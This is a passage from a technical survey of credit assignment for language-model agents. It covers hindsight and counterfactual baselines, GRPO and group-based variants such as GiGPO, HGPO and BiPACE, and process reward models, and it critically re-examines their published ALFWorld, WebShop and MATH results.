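E[V(s,Φ) ∇log π(a|s)] = E[V(s,Φ) · E[∇log π(a|s) | s,Φ]]

to the expected update. If Φ carries no information about the action, the inner average is the ordinary average of the score, which is zero, so the baseline adds no bias. Mesnard and colleagues prove that under this condition the variance of the advantage estimate can't be higher than with V(s).

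Suppose the agent in the running example cannot see whether a task is easy or hard, but the difficulty can be read from a log file afterwards. Using the log changes the best baseline from 0.5 for every task to 0.85 for easy tasks and 0.15 for hard ones. This reduces the variance of the gradient estimate from 0.0619 to 0.0313, the same variance as if the agent had seen the difficulty from the start.

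If Φ reveals something about the action, the baseline can remove credit that the action should receive. In the extreme case, where Φ is the return, the baseline equals the return and the agent learns nothing. Even a little information about the action can be just as damaging when the action's effect is small. In the easy state, a baseline that averages only 0.10 more after the good action than after the bad one removes the entire difference between them. Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction that works for any Φ, which is to multiply the baseline by π(a|s)/P(a|s,Φ). With the return as Φ, this gives the return version of hindsight credit assignment. But the correction can increase the variance, so they prefer a Φ that does not need it.

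Sometimes a designer already knows what an action could not have affected, such as an opponent's private observations at that moment in the game StarCraft II. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this kind of knowledge with two language models, a "thinker" that helps and a solver that answers. The thinker's baseline is the reward the solver gets alone, in a separate sample that the thinker's writing could not have affected.

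In the general method, a network learns Φ from the whole run. Training rewards it for predicting the return and penalises it if a classifier can guess the action from Φ. A weak classifier can therefore leave information about the action in Φ. Mesnard and colleagues tested the method on a simple task in which the agent had to match a number and received a noisy reward. An ordinary policy gradient got much worse as the noise grew, while their method was almost unaffected. With very little noise, though, their method did worse than usual because Φ still contained traces of the action, so it treated effects of the agent's choice as luck. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

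In another task, picking up a key earns nothing until the agent opens a door at the end for a reward of 1. In between, the agent collects ten apples, and in the harder version all of them are worth either 1 or 10 for the whole episode. The apples' value can change the return by 90, while the key changes it by 1. An ordinary actor-critic method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80 per cent of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment learned to open it quickly and consistently, and outperformed both versions of hindsight credit assignment. When every apple was worth 1, it matched the actor-critic's perfect score, while the hindsight methods struggled even to collect the apples.

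### Crediting the reward instead of the state

Later states often reveal which action an agent took earlier, even when that action had nothing to do with the reward. Suppose an agent can save a log file before starting a task, and the file doesn't affect success. Every later state either contains the file or doesn't, so h is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the alternative. The state version of hindsight credit assignment then gives the entire reward, divided by π, to the action taken and nothing to the alternative, exactly as REINFORCE does. The result is still correct on average over many runs, but the method no longer has an advantage over REINFORCE.

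A language model is the extreme case. Its state contains everything it has written, so every later state includes every earlier action. Applying the state version literally to text therefore always gives REINFORCE.

Meulemans and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 with counterfactual contribution analysis, or COCOA. They showed that crediting the states in which rewards occur makes hindsight credit assignment drift towards the high variance of REINFORCE. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) summarises the remedy: COCOA measures an action's contribution to a learned representation of the rewarding event, which reduces spurious credit. For an event u, the contribution is

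P(u|s,a) / P(u|s) − 1

If u is "the task succeeded", saving an irrelevant file doesn't change the probability of u, so the action's contribution is zero. The representation has to leave out the file but keep everything that determines the reward, or the average credit will be wrong. COCOA also has to estimate the contributions with a learned model, so an action's effect is still hard to detect when it is small.

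### Imitating the runs that went well

Some methods don't assign credit to actions. A decision transformer learns to predict the action in a recorded run from the state and the run's eventual return. Given a high target return, it produces the action that usually came before such a return. The policy it learns is h(a|s,g), the same hindsight probability that hindsight credit assignment uses only to weigh credit.

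When the environment is random, an agent trained to imitate the actions that preceded a requested return also imitates actions that were merely lucky. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) demonstrates this with a gambling task that offers one safe action, which gives a reward of 1, and two gambles that can win or lose. Suppose a gamble gives 3 or −5 with equal probability. Only gambling can produce a return of 3, so an agent asked for that return gambles every time and averages −1. More data would not help, because every recorded return of 3 did follow a gamble.

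The paper also includes a risky shortcut in the game Connect Four. The agent can win by playing perfectly, or it can win faster by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column, which works only if the otherwise perfect opponent fails to block. Both wins produce the same return.

In the running example, asking for success favours the good action, but only weakly where most attempts succeed anyway. In the easy state, the agent would choose the good action 53 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that chose by advantage would always take it.

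*You Can't Count on Luck* proposes ESPER, which groups runs independently of the environment's chance events and conditions on each group's average return. Lucky and unlucky gambles then fall into the same group, and the agent sees their average of −1. ESPER removes information about luck in order to choose an action, whereas counterfactual credit assignment removes information about the action from its summary of the run in order to subtract luck.

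### Hindsight for language-model agents

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which adds hindsight credit to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for agents that act over many turns. GRPO alone gives every action in a run the same credit, based on how the run's reward compares with those of other attempts at the task. Learning h for every possible piece of text would be impractical, so HCAPO puts the successful final state into the model's prompt and has the model score each action it took. An action's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, sharpened by a temperature setting. HCAPO divides each score by the mean score of all the actions in the run, clips the ratio and multiplies it by the discounted return.

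The original guarantee no longer holds after these changes. The score a model assigns to an action when given a successful outcome may not match how often the policy's successful runs contain that action. Dividing by the run's average score departs further from the theory, which divides by the policy's probability of the same action in the same state. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.9 whether or not the run succeeds, and an unusual one has a probability of 0.2 that rises to 0.4 given success. The correct ratios are 1 and 2. If these are the only two actions in the run, the mean score is 0.65 and HCAPO's ratios before clipping are about 1.4 and 0.6, so the irrelevant action gets more credit than the useful one.

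Even exact ratios would not restore the guarantee. The theorem behind Q averages over runs that began with any action, but HCAPO applies the ratio to runs that already contain the action, so it counts the action's effect twice. In the easy state it would give 0.95 and 0.75 instead of 0.90 and 0.80. These values still rank the actions correctly. But HCAPO also sets negative hindsight signals to zero in successful runs, which removes the blame that exact hindsight would give a bad action when it happens to succeed.

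The case for HCAPO therefore rests on its results. The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. GiGPO is a rival method that compares actions taken in recurring states.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% ± 5.2 | 66.1% ± 3.7 |
| GiGPO | 90.8% ± 1.3 | 72.8% ± 3.2 |
| HCAPO | 91.4% ± 2.3 | 73.8% ± 2.8 |

HCAPO clearly improves on GRPO, but its lead over GiGPO is well within the spread between seeds, and Tan and colleagues took the rivals' figures from earlier papers. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised HCAPO's score on ALFWorld to 96.9 per cent. Scoring takes only about 8 per cent of training time because the model reads the recorded actions without generating new text. On WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO learned to finish in about 5.8 steps, against 7.8 with GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute this to hindsight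 removing redundant actions, though a discount below 1 would also favour shorter runs.

Zhang's more basic objection is that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution. A model told that a gamble paid off may well judge the gamble sensible. Zhang makes a similar point about C3, which replaces one turn with a default and usually has a language model estimate how the run would have gone. The result depends on the default and on the model's guess, unless someone checks it by restoring the state and trying the alternative.

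*RELACE* (2026) is one of several newer methods that fix parts of the calculation. It scores the same action twice with the same frozen policy, once with the final observation in the prompt and once without. This compares the action with itself, so in the example above it could recover the correct ratios of 1 and 2. It also uses both failed and successful runs. But it still relies on the model's score with the outcome in the prompt being a good estimate of the true hindsight probability.

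*GraphHCA* (2026) calculates the ratio from success probabilities instead of asking the model. By Bayes' rule, the ratio for a success is Q(s,a)/V(s). In a deterministic environment this equals V(s′)/V(s), which a trainer can estimate from how often runs succeed from each state. The earlier example shows why the proof covers only deterministic transitions. The worse queue has a true ratio of 0.43/0.50, or 0.86, but after the lucky draw the ratio of state values is 0.85/0.50, or 1.7. The method would then reward the wrong choice because an easy task happened to follow it.

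*TreeHCA* (2026) uses hindsight scores based on the reference answer to decide where to collect alternative continuations. A misleading score can waste rollouts on an unimportant step, but those rollouts still show what happens after a different action.

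## Which actions do language-model trainers compare with one another?

Many language-model trainers have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the results, instead of using critics or hindsight scores. An action's credit then depends on which other actions the trainer compares it with.

The best-known method of this kind is GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of N responses. A response with return Rᵢ gets the advantage

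Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Every token in the response receives this same number. The group mean estimates the state value at the prompt from N rollouts, so GRPO does not need a critic. If the easy and hard tasks of the running example are two separate prompts, their group means will be near 0.85 and 0.15. Subtracting each group's mean from its own rewards removes the effect of the prompt, apart from sampling error.

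The mean of a group of N responses includes the response's own return, so each response's difference from the mean is (N − 1)/N times its difference from the mean of the others. In a group of eight, the factor is 7/8 for every response, so the average update keeps its direction.

GRPO does not remove any differences in state value that arise after the prompt. Suppose one prompt can lead to either task, because the agent must open a ticket to learn which one it has. Half the runs get the easy task and half get the hard one, but the baseline is 0.5 for all of them. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a success in either state gives +0.5 to the action taken, whether it was good or bad. The credit is still right on average, but it is noisier. In the earlier comparison of baselines, a constant 0.5 needed 99 runs, while V(s) needed 50.

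Long runs make this worse because more actions share the same score. In Zhang's example, a failed run has one bad tool call near the start, and the dozens of sound actions after it get just as much blame.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

When success earns 1 and failure 0, the returns for a prompt with success rate p have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by this deviation changes how much each prompt counts. The table gives the figures for large groups.

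| Success rate | Standard deviation | Credit for a success | Credit for a failure | Weight of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | +4.36 | −0.23 | 4.6 |

Without the division, a prompt's average update is the gradient of its success rate p, so training raises the average success rate over all prompts. The division multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)). A prompt with a success rate of 0.05 or 0.95 then counts 2.3 times as much as one with a rate of 0.5. In effect, training maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p.

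The effect is weaker in small groups. When a prompt has a success rate of 0.05, all the responses fail in 66 per cent of groups of eight, and those groups produce no update. Averaged over all groups of eight, this prompt counts only about 1.3 times as much as one with a success rate of 0.5.

Zichen Liu and colleagues objected in 2025 that the division creates a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard prompts get disproportionately large gradients. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. The objection is correct if the aim is the highest average success rate. The division emphasises hard prompts, which a trainer might want, but it gives the same emphasis to prompts the model has almost mastered.

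In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested their method, GiGPO, with and without the division. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent succeeded on 90.8 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with the division and 90.2 per cent without it. On WebShop, it succeeded on 72.8 per cent with the division and 75.2 per cent without it. Leaving the division out seemed to help on the harder tasks, but the differences are no larger than the spread between the three seeds.

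### Comparing steps within runs

VinePPO handles later states by restoring each one and sampling fresh continuations. This takes a lot of computation for an agent, and some environments can't be restored at all. GiGPO instead compares steps from runs the trainer already has. Eight runs start from the same task and the same initial situation, and agents often return to a page or room that they or another run have visited. GiGPO groups all the steps at which the agent saw exactly the same observation, from any run and any point in it. It subtracts the group's mean discounted return from each step's discounted return, then adds this step-level advantage to the GRPO advantage of the whole run.

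Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results. One run clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and succeeds. Another run moves to the next page and eventually fails. If the purchase comes one step after the second click and γ is 0.95, the three actions earn the following credit before any division:

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Return minus group mean |
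|---|---|---|
| Click the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Click the wrong item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is sensible, but clicking the wrong item earns credit because the agent later recovered. GiGPO compares actions at a finer level than GRPO but still scores each one by how its run ended.

Dividing by the standard deviation can distort credit in groups this small. Suppose two runs pass through the same page and both succeed, but one takes an extra step, so their returns are 0.95 and 0.90. Dividing turns their deviations from the mean into credits of +1 and −1, the same as if one run had succeeded and the other had failed.

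GiGPO clearly outperformed GRPO and added only about half a second to a training iteration of roughly 363 seconds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld rose from 72.8 per cent with GRPO to 86.7 per cent with GiGPO. Removing either the step-level or the run-level advantage made the agents perform worse. Early in training, more than 20 per cent of the groups contained ten or more steps, because the agents kept repeating themselves. Later, most groups had six to eight steps, or roughly one visit from each run.

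### Equal observations with different histories

Suppose that a shopping agent reaches a checkout page that doesn't show which size it selected earlier. The agent's memory, which is part of its prompt, does contain that choice. It can buy the item or go back to check. If both histories and both actions are equally common, the chances of success might be those of the running example:

| Size chosen earlier | Action | Chance of success | Average credit within the pooled group | Average credit within the same history |
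|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Buy | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.05 |
| Right | Go back | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.05 |
| Wrong | Go back | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.05 |
| Wrong | Buy | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.05 |

GiGPO would put all four kinds of step in one group with a mean of 0.5. Going back would then get −0.3 after the wrong size is selected, when it is the better choice, and +0.3 after the right size is selected, when it is the worse choice.

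*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a bias. It does bias the advantage estimate, but its effect on the policy is milder. After the agent has selected the right size, the pooled mean is too low by 0.35 for both actions, so their estimated advantages still differ by 0.10. An error that is the same for every action in a state cancels out of the average update, so the pooled mean mostly adds noise.

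The proof that baselines are harmless doesn't always apply to GiGPO. Its groups can contain several steps from the same run, and the return from an earlier visit to the state includes any reward the current action led to, so the baseline depends partly on that action. Dividing by a standard deviation calculated from the same returns causes a similar problem.

A trainer could compare only steps with the same observation and the same history, but such groups are small. In the checkout example, a single return has a variance of 0.1275, so estimating V(s) from m other steps in the same state gives an average squared error of 0.1275/m. A group that mixes histories has an average squared error of at least 0.35², or 0.1225, however many steps it contains, and about 0.154 with eight other steps. One other step with the same history therefore gives a more accurate estimate, on average, than eight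 with mixed histories.

If the two histories had values of 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the pooled group of eight would have an error of 0.034, and the trainer would need at least eight steps with the same history to do better. Narrow groups are noisier, so they are better than wide ones only when the state effect is large.

If a group contains only one step, the group's mean return is that step's own return. The step-level advantage is therefore zero whatever happened, and only the run-level advantage remains.

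### Using what happened before and after

HGPO, by He and colleagues, compares each step with others in both wide and narrow groups. The widest group contains every step with the same observation. The next keeps only those that also share the previous observation, and so on back through K earlier steps, where K is the length of the agent's memory. HGPO calculates the step's advantage in each group and averages the results, giving more weight to groups with longer shared histories. With K = 2, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from the widest group to the narrowest.

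In the checkout example, the narrower groups separate the two sizes if the agent made its choice within the last K steps. They also separate histories whose differences don't matter, such as looking through the same drawers in a different order. He and colleagues measured how quickly matches become rarer as more of the history must agree, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model with K = 4. On ALFWorld, about 97 per cent of steps shared their observation with at least one other step, but only 54 per cent also shared the two observations before it, and 19 per cent shared all four. On WebShop, only 9 per cent shared all four. Training only on complete matches failed.

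He et al. also offer a proof that HGPO balances bias against variance. The proof adds up the variances of the different groups' advantages as if those advantages were uncorrelated. But the groups are nested, and each advantage includes the same step's return, so averaging removes much less noise than the formula implies. The upper bound on the variance still holds.

In He and colleagues' tests, HGPO helped the smaller model more. With K = 4, its success rate on WebShop was 78.1 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.2 per cent for GiGPO, but for the 7-billion-parameter model the rates were closer, at 79.3 and 77.8 per cent. They suggest that the smaller model takes longer and more redundant routes, which leads to more mismatched histories. Giving the agent a longer memory helped at least as much as the grouping, raising GiGPO's result for the smaller model on WebShop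 from 66.5 to 73.2 per cent.

*SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) uses what happened afterwards to tell states apart. Two steps with equal observations must come from different states if they offer different actions or, in a deterministic environment, if the same action led to different rewards or next states. SHADOW gives each step in such a pair zero weight in the other's baseline. It then works backwards, since separating two later states can reveal that the states before them differed too. Steps that followed identical actions from the same start must come from the same state, and SHADOW gives these extra weight.

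If one run bought the item and earned a reward while another bought it and earned nothing, SHADOW would separate the two checkout pages. It could not separate them from the rewards if every run with the right size bought the item and every run with the wrong size went back, because the two groups would have no action in common. SHADOW also assumes that the environment is deterministic. If an action's outcome depends on chance, different rewards may reflect luck, and separating the winning runs from the losing ones would remove the comparison the trainer needs.

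SHADOW also replaces the run's final return with generalised advantage estimation, using its weighted averages as state values. This reduces the influence of later actions but makes grouping mistakes more serious because, as with a learned critic, an error in the next state's value can favour one action over another. With the 7-billion-parameter model, SHADOW reached 97.7 per cent on ALFWorld and 81.5 per cent on WebShop, compared with 90.1 and 76.3 per cent for GiGPO.

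### Comparing similar states

The methods described so far check whether two observations are identical. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar they are. Its method, ProxMO, scores similarity up to 1 by comparing the words in the two observations, giving rare words more weight. A step's baseline is the average return of all the runs, weighted by exp(similarity/0.1), so close matches count most.

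Fang and colleagues present this as a remedy for groups of one, but their formula includes the step's own return in the baseline, with a similarity of 1. If the observations in the other seven runs have a similarity of 0.5, the step's own return makes up 95 per cent of the baseline, and its credit is only about 5 per cent of the difference between its return and the others. At a similarity of 0.9, the credit is 72 per cent of that difference. A step in an unusual state therefore still gets almost no step-level credit, although the credit falls gradually as similarity decreases. The formula also compares only steps with the same number, so it leaves out a run that reaches the same page two steps later.

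ProxMO also adjusts the run-level advantage for difficulty, giving more credit for a success on a hard task and less blame for a failure on an easy one. With the published settings, the adjustment never exceeds 2.3 per cent, which is much smaller than the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Fang and colleagues report that removing it made results worse on every type of ALFWorld task, but an adjustment this small is unlikely to be the cause. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ProxMO reached 94.5 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with 89.5 per cent for GiGPO.

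Similar wording is an imperfect guide to which steps to compare, since one word can decide whether an action succeeds. *BIPACE* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the model's activations from one late layer at the last token of each step's prompt, and groups steps whose activations point in nearly the same direction. The prompt includes the agent's recent history, so this method can separate two identical checkout pages with different histories, though it isn't guaranteed to. In theory, if states with similar activations also have similar values, the error in the baseline is at most proportional to the radius of the groups. Where all states look nearly alike, as in some versions of Sokoban, all steps can end up in one group.

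BiPACE had fewer groups of one than exact matching on ALFWorld:

| Training iteration | Exact matching | BiPACE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.2% | 17.3% |
| 75 | 33.1% | 17.2% |
| 140 | 20.7% | 14.1% |

These are shares of groups, however, and a group of one contains only one step. Over the first 130 iterations, exact matching left 27.3 per cent of groups with a single member, but the average group had 7.5 members. Only about 3.6 per cent of steps therefore had no other step to be compared with, which agrees with He and colleagues' measurement. BiPACE reduced this to about 1.5 per cent. In TextCraft, a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, the same calculation gives a reduction from about 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Finding comparisons for isolated steps can explain only a small part of any improvement on ALFWorld. Larger groups also make the baselines of the other steps less noisy, but they risk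 mixing states with different values.

### Can a common mean tell two actions apart?

Wang and colleagues argue that "subtracting a common mean cannot distinguish between" two actions taken in comparable states, so BiPACE also averages the returns of all the steps in a group with the same action. This average estimates Q(s,a), and subtracting the group mean from it estimates the advantage.

Subtracting a common mean can distinguish the good action from the bad one on average, because each step's own return carries information about its action. In the easy state, subtracting V(s) from each return gives the good action an average of +0.05 and the bad one −0.05, as in the earlier comparison of baselines. Averaging the returns of m steps that took the same action reduces the variance of the Q estimate, from 0.09 to 0.09/m for the good action, but does not correct a bias. In an appendix, Wang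 and colleagues describe their method as an estimator supported by its results and do not claim that its gradient is unbiased.

Even the reduction in noise may not affect the policy. If four of the eight steps in a group take the good action and all succeed, while the other four take the bad action and three succeed, the group's mean success rate is 0.875.

| Credit for the four bad actions | Three successes | One failure | Total |
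|---|---|---|---|
| Own return minus group mean | +0.125 each | −0.875 | −0.5 |
| Average for the action minus group mean | −0.125 each | −0.125 | −0.5 |

If the four responses were the same text in the same context, both methods would produce the same update. In practice, the agents write out their reasoning before they act, so the responses differ. Using each step's own return reinforces the reasoning in the three lucky cases and strongly discourages it in the fourth, while averaging discourages all four equally. Averaging removes luck from the credit for particular wordings, but it would also remove a real difference if one response contained a plan that helped later.

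The ablation on ALFWorld gives this explanation only partial support. Each result is the mean over three seeds.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GiGPO, as published | 90.8% |
| Grouping by activations only | 93.0% |
| With the average return for the same action | 97.1% |
| With the mean of different actions as baseline, actions identified by command | 93.0% |
| With the mean of different actions as baseline, actions identified by the first eight tokens | 95.8% |
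| Grouping by similar text, with the average return for the same action | 95.4% |

Comparing each step with steps that took a different command did no better than grouping steps by activations alone. Identifying actions by the first eight tokens of the response worked better, but those tokens are usually reasoning, because the prompt tells the agent to reason before giving its command. Grouping by simple text similarity came within two points of grouping by the model's activations. The full method did best, but these results do not show that separating the commands is the reason.

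The 97.1 per cent also calls for caution, because Wang and colleagues took each seed's best result from 30 checkpoints. Each result is consistent with a test on 128 tasks. On a test of that size, a model with a true success rate of 95 per cent would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the best of many checkpoints tends to owe part of its score to luck. Wang and colleagues also took GiGPO's 90.8 per cent from the original paper without running the method again.

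### Borrowing outcomes from other runs

All these methods still rely largely on how each run ended. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* that early in training on ALFWorld, about 22 per cent of the steps in failed runs made progress, while about 65 per cent of the steps in successful runs did not. Their method, GraphGPO, merges all the runs into one graph, with a node for each state and an edge for each action. It then finds the shortest recorded route from every state to the goal and gives more credit to actions that lead to states closer to the goal.

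A good step in a failed run can then earn credit because another run continued from the same state and succeeded. In the earlier search example, clicking the wrong item would no longer get credit for the recovery, because returning to the results page made the route longer.

The shortest route describes what the best sequence of recorded actions could achieve, while the advantage depends on what the current policy usually does. A state from which one run in eight succeeds can therefore look as close to the goal as one from which all eight succeed. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, their credit ranks actions by remaining distance to the goal. In a random environment, a single lucky success would make every state before it look close to the goal.

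Merging different states is also more dangerous here than in GiGPO. If the graph treats the two checkout pages as one, runs that chose the wrong size appear to have a route to the goal, because runs that chose the right size made successful purchases from that page. Selecting the wrong size would then get as much credit as selecting the right one. This error does not cancel, because it affects the value of the state an action leads to.

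*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that actions come from the same state. It trains search agents that summarise their work when the context fills up and cite the earlier turns that provided important evidence. The method matches similar cited turns across runs, for example two searches that retrieved many of the same documents. A turn gets extra credit if at least two successful runs cite it and no failed run does. It gets extra blame if failed runs cite it repeatedly and no successful run does. If both kinds of run cite it, it gets no extra weight. Yin and colleagues call this intra-group rescaling, because it multiplies each run's GRPO advantage by a factor that varies between turns.

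The rescaling cannot make a negative advantage positive, so a good search in a failed run is still penalized. It also assumes that turns contribute independently to the result, the condition that Minsky thought limited this kind of credit. If agents make a certain search only after finding a decisive clue, that search will appear mainly in successful runs and receive credit that belongs to the state. The method still beat the best competing method on the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions.

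### How much the choice of group matters

The grouping methods reached similar success rates on ALFWorld, but their gains over GiGPO vary widely because their comparisons use different figures for GiGPO. All the results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Success rate | GiGPO's rate in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| HGPO, memory of two steps | 95.4% | 93.3% |
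| HGPO, memory of four steps | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| SHADOW | 97.7% | 90.1% |
| ProxMO | 94.5% | 89.5% |
| BiPACE, best checkpoints | 97.1% | 90.8% |

GiGPO's success rates on ALFWorld range from 89.5 to 95.6 per cent. This spread of about six points is as large as most of the claimed improvements over GiGPO. BiPACE and SHADOW beat its highest result by 1.5 and 2.1 points, respectively. With success rates this close to 100 per cent and three seeds for each method, ALFWorld can't show which way of grouping is best.

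The comparison on TextCraft is fairer because Wang and colleagues ran every method themselves with the same code. They again used the best checkpoints, but this time for every method. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 76.5 per cent, GiGPO 87.0, HGPO 87.5 and BiPACE 91.1. The spread between seeds was two to three points. Comparing actions at matching observations added more than ten points to GRPO, and the best refinement added about four more.

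## Should a process reward model score the position reached or the step taken?

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Trainers use process scores to choose among a model's solutions and to reward individual steps during reinforcement learning. The reward model's training labels determine what these scores measure.

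### Labels from human readers

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired people to label each step of mathematics solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. The labellers knew the right answer but did not see a worked solution. Their data set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The reward model learned to predict the label at the end of each step, and a solution's score was the product of the probabilities that its steps were correct.

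Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions solved 78.2 per cent of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, selection by the process reward model solved 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. The two large reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small ones on identical solutions. Process labels gave better results at every data set size. They attribute this to step labels marking the first error, which a reward model trained on outcome labels has to infer. They used the scores only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

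A step can be correct without being useful. Early in the project, labellers extended solutions one acceptable step at a time, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". A valid step can even lower the chance of success, for example by starting a calculation too long for the model to finish without a mistake.

Some labels also depend on what came before the step. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a convention in which annotators find the first significant error and mark every later step incorrect. A sound step after a mistake then gets a bad label because of the position it started from. In *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, an early error doesn't automatically make unchanged later steps wrong. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by ending the labels at the first error.

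A step's correctness is harder to judge outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an agent's single action is often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so trainers must estimate its quality from eventual outcomes. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one language model to label the steps of a question-answering agent and compared the labels with those of a stronger model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for whether a piece of reasoning added useful information.

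### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with rollouts. It defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and used a 7-billion-parameter model to complete each partial solution eight times. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, which estimates Q for the model that writes the completions. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is right and 0 otherwise.

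The hard label has an expected value of 1 − (1 − Q)⁸. In the running example, that is almost 1 for both actions in the easy state, but 0.83 for the good action and 0.57 for the bad one in the hard state. The hard label therefore nearly erases the difference between the actions on easy tasks and magnifies it on hard ones. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because they fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

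They then trained Mistral-7B with PPO, rewarding it at the end of every step. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent when the reward came from an outcome reward model. On the easier GSM8K problems, it rose from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent for the outcome reward model. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), most step labels still come from human annotators or sampled continuations.

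### When the better position follows the worse step

A score that predicts success from the position reached has the same weakness as ranking actions by Q. Suppose a model is working on two solutions and takes one step in each.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Score for the position | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Helpful | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

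Scoring the position ranks the harmful step higher because the solution containing it is still more likely to succeed. This ranking is useful to someone who can finish only one of the two solutions, but using it to decide which step to encourage would favor the wrong one.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, show how scoring the position reached affects beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several next steps from each, and keeps the highest-scoring results. In their example, the search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20, because the first began from a better position. The search then has fewer different routes to explore. They acknowledge that this doesn't matter for every problem, and matters least when the search can keep many partial solutions.

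Their remedy is to add the step's advantage to the position score:

score = Q^π(s,a) + α A^μ(s,a)

Here π is the policy being improved, μ is a second policy called the prover, and α is the weight on the advantage. If μ were the same as π, the harmful step in the table would score 0.7 − 0.2α and the helpful one 0.3 + 0.2α, so the helpful step would score higher whenever α is above 1.

### Why progress needs a separate prover

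In reinforcement learning, adding the policy's own advantage A to Q, weighted by α, has almost no effect. Since A = Q − V, the combined score is (1 + α)Q − αV, and the V term is a baseline that drops out of the expected update. The expected update is therefore 1 + α times as large but has the same direction. A weak policy's own advantages are also close to zero on most steps, because it usually fails whatever it does next.

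A very strong prover is no better, since it succeeds from nearly every position. Its chance of success stays the same whether the policy takes a useful step or merely restates the question. Setlur and colleagues argue that a good prover must succeed noticeably more often after some of the policy's steps than after others, without ranking those steps too differently from the policy's own values. Assuming exact values, they prove a lower bound on the improvement from one small update. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's actions and falls when those advantages conflict with the policy's own.

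One way to build a prover is to let the policy make K attempts and keep a correct one if there is one. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table shows how K changes the gap between the good and the bad action in the running example.

| Prover | Hard state (good / bad) | Gap | Easy state (good / bad) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
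| The policy itself | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.59 / 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.9999 / 0.9984 | 0.0015 |
| Best of 32 | 0.999 / 0.966 | 0.03 | 1.00 / 1.00 | Almost 0 |

Allowing four attempts makes the action effect two and a half times as large on the hard task and nearly eliminates it on the easy one. With 32 attempts, the effect is small on both tasks. Math-Shepherd's hard label behaves like a best-of-8 prover, except that it scores the position reached rather than the change made by the step.

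Setlur and colleagues tested their verifiers on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For the smallest model, a best-of-4 prover gave better search results than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover at every search size. The 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the largest model than the largest model was for itself.

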